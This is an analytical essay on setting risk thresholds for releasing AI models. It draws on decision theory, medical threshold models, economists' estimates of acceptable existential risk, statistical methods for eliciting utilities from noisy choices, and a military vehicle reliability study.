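The rule also compares only release and delay, but a developer can often wait a short time, learn more and then decide. Suppose a model is either safe, with no risk of catastrophe, or dangerous, with a 10% risk. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, so the overall risk is 1%, half the executive's limit of 2%. Immediate release has a higher expected utility (0.99) than a year's delay (0.98).

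Now suppose that three months of tests would show which kind of model it is, and that the executive's utility for a three-month delay is 0.995. If the model turns out to be safe, the developer releases it then. If it turns out to be dangerous, the developer holds it back for the rest of the year. The expected utility of testing is

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.9935

which is better than releasing now. Economists call this gain the *option value* of waiting. With such a test available, immediate release is the best choice only if the overall risk is below about 0.6%, so a developer that applied the simple 2% limit would release too early.

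Real tests are less informative. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models tests in which a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe passes nine times out of ten. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improve the expected outcome in the model, because the developer can release sooner after a run of passes and later after a run of failures. The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to each result rather than a fixed release date. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

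In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reached a related conclusion about whole economies: a society that can learn about a technology's risks over time should adopt it gradually. If the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

### The same rule in medicine

Doctors have had a rule of this kind for decades. When a patient may or may not have a disease, treatment helps if the patient is ill and does needless harm if they are well. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how likely the disease has to be before treatment is worthwhile. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the basic threshold as

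1 / (1 + *B*/*H*)

where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat any patient whose chance of having the disease is above 10%.

For an AI release, delay corresponds to the treatment, and a model that would cause a catastrophe corresponds to a patient with the disease. Delaying such a model raises the utility from 0 to *w*, so *B* is *w*. Delaying a harmless model lowers the utility from 1 to *w*, so *H* is 1 − *w*. Putting these into the formula gives a threshold of 1 − *w*, the same as before.

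Pauker and Kassirer also allowed for tests, which gave them two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result could change the decision. In the example of the safe or dangerous model, the 0.6% limit is the lower threshold.

According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have not used the model widely because its thresholds are often "implausibly different" from the ones they act on. This may be because people don't follow expected utility theory, or because the original model made no explicit allowance for patients' own values. In the researchers' revised version, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as the harms of the disease has a threshold twice as high. They also found that guidelines on recurrent blood clots commonly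 call a 30% risk over five years high and a 3% risk low, without making clear how those figures were calculated. AI developers are in a similar position but have much less data.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same harm twice, once in the probabilities and again in the utilities. This could easily happen with harm from rivals. An executive who is asked about a year's delay may give it a lower utility because they imagine competitors releasing something dangerous in the meantime. If the analyst then adds a background risk of 5%, that harm is counted twice and the limit comes out too high. The interviewer has to say clearly whether the sure option includes what rivals might do.

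### How much risk would faster growth justify?

Economists have also estimated *w* without interviewing anyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) started with the value Americans place on a life, roughly $10 million, inferred from how they trade money against small risks of death. That is about $250,000 per year of life, or six times the average person's annual consumption. Jones then assumed how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and asked how much risk of human extinction a planner acting for everyone should accept for faster growth.

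In the first of two models, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it runs. As people become richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more. The planner should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the annual risk.

How soon that happens depends on the curve. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, the planner stops after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. If the utility of extra consumption falls faster, at what economists call a risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%.

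If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and real estimates are not nearly precise enough to distinguish 1% from 2%.

The second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt AI. The highest acceptable risk is

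1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future if AI goes well)

This is 1 − *w* again, with the future without AI as the sure option. The ratio is that future's utility on a scale where extinction is 0 and success is 1. Jones assumed that without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year. The table shows the highest acceptable risk for different benefits.

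| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1% risk because, with a risk aversion of 2, utility has a ceiling. If a year of life today has a value of 6, a year with infinite consumption has a value of 7. Raising the value from 6 to 7 would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, which halves the figure.

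Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. If AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, and the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter. An executive who expects AI to cure most diseases could therefore have a much lower *w* than one who expects it only to make people richer, even if they have the same attitude to extinction. If a question offers "large benefits" without describing them, their answers won't show whether they differ in the benefits they expect or in their attitude to extinction.

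Jones did not intend the results as a verdict on whether to stop AI. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk is the same. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the limits. The calculation also leaves out safety research, and Jones notes that delay may be best while the risk can be reduced.

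### What happens when the assumptions change

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, made a similar calculation and found much lower limits. With 30% growth and a 3% annual discount rate, their planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction under logarithmic utility, but only 0.28% with a risk aversion of 1.5. (Their text misprints this as 0.0028%.) With a risk aversion of 2, the limit is about one in 87,000, thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%.

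Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about how close people already are to the maximum utility. For a risk aversion of 2, Jones puts a year of life today at six-sevenths of the maximum. Growiec and Prettner give bare subsistence a utility of zero, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which puts them at 99.998% of the maximum. But this would also mean that someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. The very low limits should therefore carry little weight, although a maximum on utility still favours caution.

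Other changes to the model can raise or lower the acceptable risk. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the blogger harsimony (2024), changed how the planner values population size. The acceptable risk, about 30% in the original model, rose to 52% when AI doubled the rate of population growth. It fell to 8% when each additional person counted for less than the last.

Houlden (2024), in a commentary on *‘The AI Dilemma’*, let the economy grow 2% a year without AI. Under almost logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk, this change cut the best time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tested a six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the lost growth outweighed the added safety, and the pause helped only when utility was close to logarithmic and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%.

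Bostrom also reached a very high limit by counting only the lives of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom supposes that superintelligent AI could extend this to 1,400. Launching it would then increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These are break-even points for life expectancy, and people would not necessarily accept risks that high. By the same arithmetic, a coin flip between dying now and doubling one's remaining lifespan is an even bet, but Bostrom concedes that few people would take it. The calculation also gives no value to the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing.

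A limit on risk can also distract from cost-effective ways to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. A model with a 1% risk of catastrophe would pass the executive's 2% limit, but spending heavily to make it safer could still be much better than releasing it as it is.

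All these economists calculate what a planner should choose for everyone. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will actually decide, and suspect that these people have an "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". They base this suspicion on the leaders' public appearances and careers, and did not measure anyone's risk tolerance.

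## How are utilities estimated from answers that contain errors?

A small error in the utility of delay can change a release limit a lot, so an analyst needs to know how far off an estimate might be. An executive who gives an indifference point of "2%" today might say "3%" next week, and an analyst who has only the first answer can't tell. Analysts can instead ask many simple questions, each a choice between one gamble and one sure option, and use the contradictions among the answers to judge how reliable the answers are.

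### From one answer to many

The idea came from psychology. In the 1920s, Louis Leon Thurstone asked people to compare stimuli, for example by saying which of two lights was brighter. The same person might give different answers at different times, so Thurstone ranked the light they picked more than half the time as brighter.

In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) had ten Harvard students and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard decide repeatedly whether to roll five dice against a poker hand shown on a card. Beating the hand won a stated amount, from 2.5 cents to $5.07, and failing to beat it cost 5 cents. Mosteller and Nogee used Thurstone's approach to define indifference, treating a person as indifferent to a gamble that they accepted half the time (Moscati, 2016, *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*).

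They gave not playing a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents a utility of −1. Suppose a gamble gives someone a one-in-three chance of winning 12 cents and a two-in-three chance of losing 5 cents, and the person accepts it half the times it is offered. They treated this person as indifferent between playing and not playing, so the gamble has an expected utility of 0. The loss is twice as likely as the win, so winning 12 cents must have a utility of 2. In this way they found the sums of money that had utilities from 0.5 to 101 for their subjects.

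The subjects played for real money, partly because Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis had argued in 1942 that answers to hypothetical questions were not good enough. An interviewer who asks about a catastrophe can only ask hypothetical questions.

By the 1990s, economists were fitting statistical models to whole sets of answers. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people 100 questions on two occasions and used the answers to compare expected utility theory with its rivals. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, used a method that took in all the answers, pointing out that earlier tests usually counted those that fitted a theory and ignored any pattern in the rest.

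*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that when people face the same risky choice twice, they pick the same option about 75% to 85% of the time. If their errors are independent and equally likely on every question, this implies that they pick the option they like less about 8% to 15% of the time.

Values that people state directly also contain errors. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) treats stated values and choices as two noisy measures of the same preference. If the noise differs between them, they can disagree a good deal even though the preference hasn't changed.

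### A model of noisy choices

*Response noise* is the part of a person's choices that varies when the same question is repeated. The most common way to represent it is the *logit model*. Let *t* be the executive's risk tolerance (1 minus the utility of a year's delay) and *r* the risk of catastrophe stated in the question. The expected utility of release exceeds that of delay by *t* − *r*, and the chance that the executive chooses release is

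1 / (1 + exp(−(*t* − *r*)/*σ*))

where *σ* is the noise parameter, in the same units as utility. When the risk equals the tolerance, the chance is 50%. When the risk is below the tolerance by one *σ*, the chance is 73%, and by three *σ*, it is 95%. With almost no noise, the executive nearly always picks the better option. With a huge amount, every choice is a coin flip.

The formula assumes that the executive adds a random error to the expected utility of each option and picks the higher total. It also assumes that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, which simplifies the algebra. Orme and Hey used the normal distribution instead.

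The executive's risk tolerance may also change, for example after they read about an accident. The interviewer would then need to estimate a range of utilities and how often each applies, rather than a single utility. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) cites a 2006 proof by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that how often a person makes each choice can uniquely identify how often each utility applies, as long as the person follows expected utility theory on each occasion. But this requires knowing how often the person makes each choice, and an hour-long interview will produce only a few answers.

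### Eight answers about one delay

Suppose an interviewer asks the executive to choose between a year's delay and release at eight different risks. The *likelihood* of a tolerance and a noise level is the probability that they would produce exactly the answers the executive gave. If *z* is 1 for each answer of "release" and −1 for each answer of "delay", the likelihood is the product, over all eight answers, of

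1 / (1 + exp(−*z*(*t* − *r*)/*σ*))

The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the pair of values that makes this product as large as possible. The table shows three sets of answers, with R for release and D for delay.

| | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% | 3% | 3.5% | 4% | Estimated tolerance | Estimated noise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean switch | R | R | R | R | D | D | D | D | anywhere from 2% to 2.5% | 0 |
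| Middle answers swapped | R | R | R | D | R | D | D | D | 2.25% | 0.39 |
| Slip at the end | R | R | R | R | D | D | D | R | 2.9% | 0.9 |

The answers in the first row show only that the tolerance is between 2% and 2.5%, and they give no sensible estimate of the noise. With a tolerance of 2.25%, the likelihood of these answers is 48% if the noise is 0.25 points and 99% if it is 0.05 points, and it approaches 100% as the noise shrinks to zero. The best fit is therefore an executive who never makes mistakes. Eight answers are too few to support that conclusion, since an executive with a noise of 0.25 points would give exactly these answers almost half the time.

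In the second row, no tolerance fits all eight answers, so at least one must be an error. This makes it possible to estimate both the tolerance and the noise. With too little noise, the two swapped answers would be nearly impossible, and with too much, the other six would be consistent only by luck. The best-fitting noise level is 0.39 points, which gives each swapped answer about a one-in-three chance. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4% to 3.1% for the tolerance, though eight answers are too few for the approximation to be accurate. The clean switch gave a narrower range only because that calculation assumed the executive made no errors.

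The third row differs from the first in one answer, perhaps because the executive misread the last question. That answer moves the estimated tolerance to 2.9%, a risk the executive had just rejected. An interviewer who sees this pattern should ask the last question again.

An analyst also can't simply apply the noise estimate to other people or other questions. The model predicts that a colleague with a tolerance of 0.1% and the same noise of 0.39 points would turn down a risk-free release 44% of the time. This absurd result occurs because the worst outcome is so bad that every other difference in utility is tiny by comparison. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, relays two warnings from economists about such models. The first is that noise levels are not comparable between sets of questions unless the analyst puts utilities on a common scale. The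 second is that, if the noise is fixed, the model can give a more risk-averse person a higher chance of taking a gamble. Some models let the noise vary from question to question, which would help here but adds quantities to estimate.

### What the prior adds

A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible tolerance before the interview. After the interview, the analyst multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the answers given that tolerance, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. These new probabilities are the *posterior*.

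Suppose only three tolerances are possible and the noise is known to be 0.5 points. Two analysts, Anna and Ben, see the swapped answers from the table above. Anna started with no opinion, while Ben thought the executive was probably cautious.

| Tolerance | Likelihood of the eight answers | Anna, before | Anna, after | Ben, before | Ben, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 33% | 4% | 80% | 25% |
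| 2% | 6.8% | 33% | 69% | 10% | 54% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 33% | 27% | 10% | 21% |

Both now consider 2% the most likely tolerance, but Ben still thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it is 1%. If the executive answered the full set three times in the same way, both analysts would put about 95% probability on a tolerance of 2%, and their priors would hardly matter. After one short interview, the priors matter a lot, so an analyst should report how the result changes under other reasonable ones.

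In practice the noise is unknown too and needs its own prior. As Helzner notes, this solves the problem of the clean switch, because a prior that assigns perfect consistency a low probability keeps the noise estimate above zero. But the prior then supplies nearly all the information about how large the noise is. Repeating some of the questions would provide better evidence of its size.

A prior also pulls estimates towards its centre. Helzner simulated 50 decision-makers and estimated how consistently each one followed expected utility. The 90% intervals contained the true value in 45 cases, as expected, but the estimates for the most consistent decision-makers were too low. A prior would likewise pull the estimate for an executive with an unusually high or low risk tolerance towards the centre.

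### Choosing the next question

Some questions are much more informative than others. If Anna's first question is about a 4% risk, the executive will probably say no whichever of the three tolerances is right. If it is about a 2% risk, an executive with a tolerance of 1% would probably refuse, and one with a tolerance of 3% would probably accept. Information is usually measured by the expected reduction in uncertainty, and by that measure the question about 2% is about seven times as informative as the one about 4%.

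An adaptive method repeats this calculation after every answer. In *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues start with a prior, update it after each answer and then ask the question they expect to be most informative for that person. In simulations, the resulting estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. In a survey of 2,000 Americans with real payments, the estimates were also more stable over time and faster to collect. These results are encouraging for interviews with busy executives, although the survey measured attitudes to ordinary risks and delays.

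The question that reveals the most about an executive's risk tolerance is not always the most useful one for deciding whether to release a model. *Active Inference with People* (2026) distinguishes experiments that aim to gain knowledge from those that aim to find the best action. If a company puts the risk of its new model at 1%, it needs to know whether the executive's tolerance is above or below 1%. Finding out whether it is 4% or 5% wouldn't change the decision.

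### Estimating many utilities at once

A real release could have dozens of possible outcomes, such as different numbers of deaths or lengths of delay. Analysts often assume that utility follows a particular curve and estimate one or two numbers that describe it. Chen and Liu instead estimate a separate utility for every amount that appears in the questions, together with the noise. They join these utilities with straight lines, which doesn't affect the fit because the answers depend only on the utilities at those amounts. They also divide each utility by the noise, which gives the measure of fit a single peak, so software searching for the best fit can't get stuck on a worse one.

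Without a curve, the estimates could zigzag, so Chen and Liu limit their shape. More money must never reduce utility, utility must not rise too steeply, and each extra dollar must add no more utility than the one before. The last condition, *concavity*, is what expected utility theory means by risk aversion. Imposing it therefore rules out risk-seeking before the first question, even though the interview is supposed to measure attitude to risk.

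The concavity condition could easily be wrong for deaths. On a scale of lives saved, concavity means that each additional death is at least as bad as the one before. Many people feel the opposite, that the first thousand deaths are a greater shock than a thousand more on top of a million. If an executive's answers fitted that pattern throughout, the method's closest fit would be a straight line, and the analyst would report that the executive was risk-neutral. Chen and Liu show that the method also works without concavity. It then needs more questions to reach the same accuracy, but for this purpose they are worth asking.

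The answers lead to one best estimate when certain conditions hold. The first is that the questions are varied enough. Suppose an interviewer asks about a 2% risk a hundred times and the executive chooses release 73 times. This shows that the tolerance is about one *σ* above 2%, but it could be 3% if *σ* is one percentage point or 2.1% if *σ* is a tenth of a point. Asking about a second level of risk would distinguish these possibilities. In general, the analyst needs at least as many independent questions as unknown quantities.

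The second condition is that some permitted set of utilities makes the chosen options better, on balance, than the rejected ones. If an executive accepted the four highest risks in the table and refused the four lowest, no permitted set would meet this condition, and the best-fitting noise estimate would be infinite. If the executive instead accepted every risk up to some level and refused every higher one, the estimate would be zero, which Chen and Liu prevent by setting a minimum in advance.

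If the questions are varied enough, the error is proportional to √(*N*/*K*), where *N* is the number of different amounts and *K* is the number of questions. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many questions, and doubling the number of amounts takes twice as many to keep the error the same. To keep the questions varied, Chen and Liu suggest working in rounds, each of which asks varied questions about the existing amounts and then introduces a new one. Starting with three amounts, 20 rounds would cover 22 amounts and take 250 questions, which would require a lot of a chief executive's time.

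The formula describes how quickly the error falls but is little help in predicting its size. The full bound contains a constant that depends on the minimum noise. With the minimum used in the paper's tests, that constant is more than 10⁸⁶. The bound also applies to utility divided by noise, so it doesn't directly limit the error in utility.

Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated person choosing between random gambles worth up to $100,000. Estimating the noise along with the utilities worked much better than fixing it at a wrong value, and the shape conditions sped up learning. But the simulated person's choices were nearly random. The noise was 10 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, so they would choose $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time.

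The estimates were still poor after many questions. In one test with 200 different amounts, the true values of utility divided by noise ranged from 0 to 0.1. After 1,000 questions, the largest error averaged 0.154 with well-varied questions and 0.236 with less varied ones. Both errors are larger than the entire range of true values. The comparison shows that varied questions help, but the tests provide little evidence about how well the method would work with a reasonably consistent executive and a handful of outcomes.

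### Separating beliefs from utilities

These methods all use gambles with stated probabilities. An analyst might prefer to study real release decisions, in which executives act on their own beliefs about the risk. Helzner examined what an analyst can infer from such choices, using the logit model with beliefs as a third unknown alongside utilities and *sensitivity* (1 divided by the noise).

In simulations, the choices gave good estimates of sensitivity but not of beliefs or utilities. Beliefs and utilities affect a choice only through the expected utility they produce together, so an executive who believes the risk is 1% and tolerates 2% is as likely to release a model as one who believes it is 3% and tolerates 4%.

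Gambles with stated probabilities avoid this problem. Helzner proves that a varied enough set of them identifies both utilities and sensitivity, given enough data. A proof in *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) also covers beliefs. It first finds utilities from choices that don't depend on beliefs, then uses those utilities to work out beliefs from other choices. An interviewer could likewise measure the executive's tolerance with stated risks before asking how risky they think the model is.

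The gain was tiny in practice, however. When Helzner replaced 25 of 50 choices based on beliefs with choices at stated probabilities, the uncertainty range for the utilities narrowed by 0.8%, and the estimates of sensitivity did not detectably improve. Increasing the number of choices based on beliefs from 25 to 50 did reduce the error in the sensitivity estimates, by 27%.

This result is weak evidence against the standard gamble. The typical simulated person was so inconsistent that they would choose the best outcome over the worst only 73% of the time, and Helzner had not designed the gambles to measure utilities. The better design that Helzner suggests for future work is a standard gamble, in which people choose between a middling outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst.

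Predicting real decisions from an interview also requires assuming that people are equally consistent whether they are given the probabilities or have to judge them. Helzner makes this assumption but does not test it. An executive might choose consistently when a card gives the risk as 2%, but much less consistently when engineers disagree about whether it is 0.1% or 10%. The interview could then measure the executive's risk tolerance correctly and still make their release decisions look more predictable than they are.

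## What happened when the method was tried on a military safety requirement?

In the 2000s, American generals tended to demand reliabilities such as 0.999 for new combat vehicles, meaning only one vehicle in a thousand would fail during a mission. Singpurwalla used gambles to measure how much reliability was worth to a military planner and concluded that such high figures were unwarranted, but the planner's answers don't support that conclusion. The study is still a close precedent for AI release thresholds, because Singpurwalla took a safety requirement that senior people had set and tried to find out what benefit justified it.

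The vehicle was a crewed ground combat vehicle, not yet designed, for Future Combat Systems, an Army programme that was to give each brigade several hundred new vehicles. The buyers had to specify how reliable it should be, and Singpurwalla hoped that the planner's utilities would help them choose. According to INCOSE, the international society of systems engineers, the Army was still defining requirements when the programme's cancellation began in 2009, after six years and $18 billion.

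### How demanding is 0.999?

In the same years, the Marine Corps was developing an amphibious troop carrier, the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle. The formal requirement was an average of 70 hours between serious failures. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, warned in its assessment *Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle (EFV)* that if the vehicle fell short, fewer than 70% of a unit's vehicles would get through a 24-hour mission without such a failure.

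If failures occur at a constant rate, the share of vehicles that complete the mission is

exp(−24/*m*)

where *m* is the average number of hours between failures. To reach 0.999, *m* would have to be about 24,000 hours, more than 300 times the Marine Corps' requirement.

Proving that a vehicle was this reliable would also be difficult, because testers would need about 72,000 hours without a failure to be 95% confident of it. The Marine Corps had planned 12,000 hours of tests by September 2005, but GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the programme would not reach that total until after 2008.

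The planner told Singpurwalla that specifications for new vehicles tended to require zero failures in 1,000 hours of operation, and called this "fanciful and without connection to the real world". Even passing such a test would not have proved the generals' figure, because the result would give 95% confidence only that at least 93% of such vehicles could complete a 24-hour mission.

### One planner and 75 choices

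The planner was a retired officer who worked as an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon. Singpurwalla asked about five reliabilities: 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The planner was to consider only military needs and ignore costs.

In 40 of the questions, the sure option was a vehicle with one of these reliabilities. The gamble gave a chance *p* of a perfectly reliable vehicle and otherwise a useless one. Singpurwalla used eight values of *p*, from 0.3 to 0.95. In the other 35 questions, the gamble's outcomes were neighbouring reliabilities instead of the extremes. For example, the planner could choose between a reliability of 0.7 for certain and a gamble that gave either 0.8 or 0.6. These questions used seven values of *p*, from 0.3 to 0.7.

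A vehicle with a reliability of 0.8 has an 80% chance of completing its mission, and so does a vehicle from a gamble with a 0.8 chance of producing a perfectly reliable one. Someone who thinks about one vehicle on one mission should therefore find these options equally good, and their utility for every reliability should equal the reliability itself.

The sure option and the gamble differ for a whole fleet. Singpurwalla (2009), in *Integrating Disparate Information*, defines a machine's chance of survival as the share that would survive among an unlimited number of similar machines. If a brigade has 300 vehicles with a reliability of 0.8, about 240 will complete the mission. With the gamble, either all 300 will or none will. A planner who needs 200 vehicles to win should greatly prefer the sure option. That planner's utility would be close to 1 at a reliability of 0.8 but close to 0 at 0.6,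 which would leave only about 180 vehicles running. The answers therefore depend heavily on whether the planner has one vehicle or a brigade in mind.

### From choices to utilities

Singpurwalla estimated the utility of each reliability with a model of noisy choices. Let *c* be the sure reliability and *p* the gamble's chance of a perfect vehicle. The model first calculates a score, *s*, from the gap between them. The score is |*p* − *c*|^*α* if *p* is higher than *c*, and minus that amount if *p* is lower. The chance that the planner takes the gamble is then

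((1 + *s*)/2)^*β*

This version comes from the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text has misplaced brackets and would make everyone risk-neutral.

The planner discriminates less well between gambles when the parameter *α* is higher. For example, if *β* is 1 and *p* is 0.1 above *c*, the planner takes the gamble 82% of the time when *α* is 0.2, but only 55% of the time when *α* is 1.

The parameter *β* describes attitude to risk. The planner is risk-neutral if it is 1, risk-averse if it is higher and risk-seeking if it is lower. For example, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 2, the planner takes the gamble half the time when

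((1 + *p* − *c*)/2)² = 1/2

which gives *p* = *c* + 0.41. A sure reliability of 0.5 therefore has a utility of 0.91. For a sure reliability of 0.7 the formula gives 1.11, which is impossible, so Singpurwalla caps the utility at 1.

In practice, *α*, which is supposed to measure discrimination, can also change the apparent attitude to risk a great deal. With *β* still at 2, the planner's utility before any cap is 0.17 above the sure reliability if *α* is 0.5, and 0.64 above it if *α* is 2.

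The model also can't represent someone who is both consistent and clearly risk-averse. For example, a planner might always give up a sure reliability of 0.8 for a gamble with more than a 0.93 chance of perfection, and never for one with less. The logit model in the previous section could represent this planner with noise close to zero, but Singpurwalla's model allows a sharp switch only where *p* equals *c*. Under the steepest curve it allows that crosses 50% at 0.93, the planner takes the gamble 46% of the time when *p* is 0.9 and 52% of the time when it is 0.95. The planner also turns down a 0.999 chance of a perfect vehicle 42% of the time. The model is therefore poorly suited to studying requirements close to 1.

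### What the answers implied

The planner took a gamble between a perfect vehicle and a useless one only if *p* was at least as high as the sure reliability. Singpurwalla read this as a tendency towards risk aversion, though a risk-neutral person would do the same. The estimated utilities were 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.93 and 0.92, so the planner appeared risk-neutral up to a reliability of 0.7 and risk-averse above it.

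The last two figures imply that the planner would rather have a vehicle with a reliability of 0.8 than one with 0.9. Singpurwalla called this drop in utility an aberration. It could happen because the model estimates the utility of each reliability separately, with its own *α* and *β*, from only eight yes-or-no answers. Chen and Liu prevent such results by requiring that utility never falls as the outcome improves. The questions also couldn't detect a drop this small, because none offered a gamble with a probability between 0.9 and 0.95.

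Singpurwalla suggests moving a utility that is out of order onto a straight line between its neighbours. The result here depends on which of the two figures is wrong.

| Reliability | Estimated utility | If 0.9 has the wrong utility | If 0.8 has the wrong utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.965 | 0.92 |
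| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third column, most of the utility is gained by a reliability of 0.8, whereas in the last column utility rises almost steadily up to a perfect vehicle. This difference could determine which design to buy. Suppose one design is certain to have a reliability of 0.8, and another is equally likely to have 0.7 or 0.9. Using the third column, the certain design is clearly better, with a utility of 0.93 compared with an expected 0.83 for the other. Using the last column, both designs have an expected utility of 0.81.

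Singpurwalla hoped that the questions about neighbouring reliabilities would avoid the drop, but the planner's answers now seemed risk-seeking and were hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. By the original estimates, the planner should have refused every gamble between 0.7 and 0.9 in favour of a sure 0.8, because 0.8 had the highest utility of the three. Singpurwalla suggested that gambles between extremes may be easier to think about. The next section describes the same inconsistency in larger samples.

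The utilities from the second set of questions followed an S-shaped curve, which Singpurwalla interpreted as roughly risk-neutral. The same planner had now seemed risk-averse, risk-seeking and risk-neutral, depending on the questions and on whether the raw answers or the fitted curve was used. Singpurwalla attributed the final shift, to risk-neutral, to the smoothing and consistency that the model imposes.

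The two formats also gave different values for an unreliable vehicle. In the first format, a reliability of 0.5 was worth half as much as perfect reliability, while in the second, reliabilities of 0.5 or below were worth little. The second result fits better with the planner's view that reliabilities below the tested range had no value, and with the needs of a brigade that can't fight with half its vehicles.

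Singpurwalla estimated the utilities both by maximum likelihood and with a Bayesian method. The results were almost identical for the first format, but the Bayesian utilities were somewhat lower throughout for the second. The prior may be partly responsible, because it puts a 59% probability on values of *β* below 1, which represent risk-seeking, even though its average is the neutral value of 1.

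A more thorough interview could have tested the planner's consistency directly. Singpurwalla mentions a proposal by Melvin Novick and Dennis Lindley to ask about every set of three outcomes and then find the utilities that best fit all the answers. The five reliabilities and two extremes make 35 such sets, and this interview covered ten. Covering all 35 would take about 260 questions, at seven or eight per set.

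### Do the answers rule out 0.999?

Singpurwalla concluded that the vehicle's military value "matures at a reliability of about .8", and that pushing for figures such as 0.999 was therefore unnecessary. Both formats give some support to the first claim. In the second format, the Bayesian estimates also showed little or no gain from raising reliability from 0.8 to 0.9. But this is one person's view of one increase in reliability, and in the first format the result depends on a utility for 0.8 that may be wrong.

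The second claim goes well beyond the data, since the planner never considered a sure reliability above 0.9. Singpurwalla left out higher values because they were "deemed unnecessary", but the study was supposed to find out whether they were needed. No gamble had a probability above 0.95 either, so the answers couldn't have shown whether a utility was 0.96 or 0.999.

The estimates suggest that there is something to gain above a reliability of 0.9. The utility at 0.9 is 0.92, and a perfect vehicle has a utility of 1 by definition, so the remaining gain is 0.08, almost as much as the planner gained from raising reliability from 0.6 to 0.7. The interview doesn't show where between 0.9 and 1 this gain occurs. 0.999 would be excessive if almost all of the gain comes before 0.95, but if the gain is spread evenly, 0.999 would be needed to capture nearly all of it.

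Testing the generals' figure would require questions about the range in dispute. An interviewer could offer a choice between a sure reliability of 0.99 and a gamble that yields either 0.999 or 0.9. A planner who valued each additional working vehicle equally would take the gamble if the chance of 0.999 was above 91%. One who saw almost no benefit beyond 0.99 would refuse unless that chance was close to 100%. The interviewer would also have to express the reliabilities as numbers of vehicles, because few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.99 and 0.999. In a brigade of 300 vehicles, 0.99 means about three breakdowns per mission, while 0.999 means about one every three missions.

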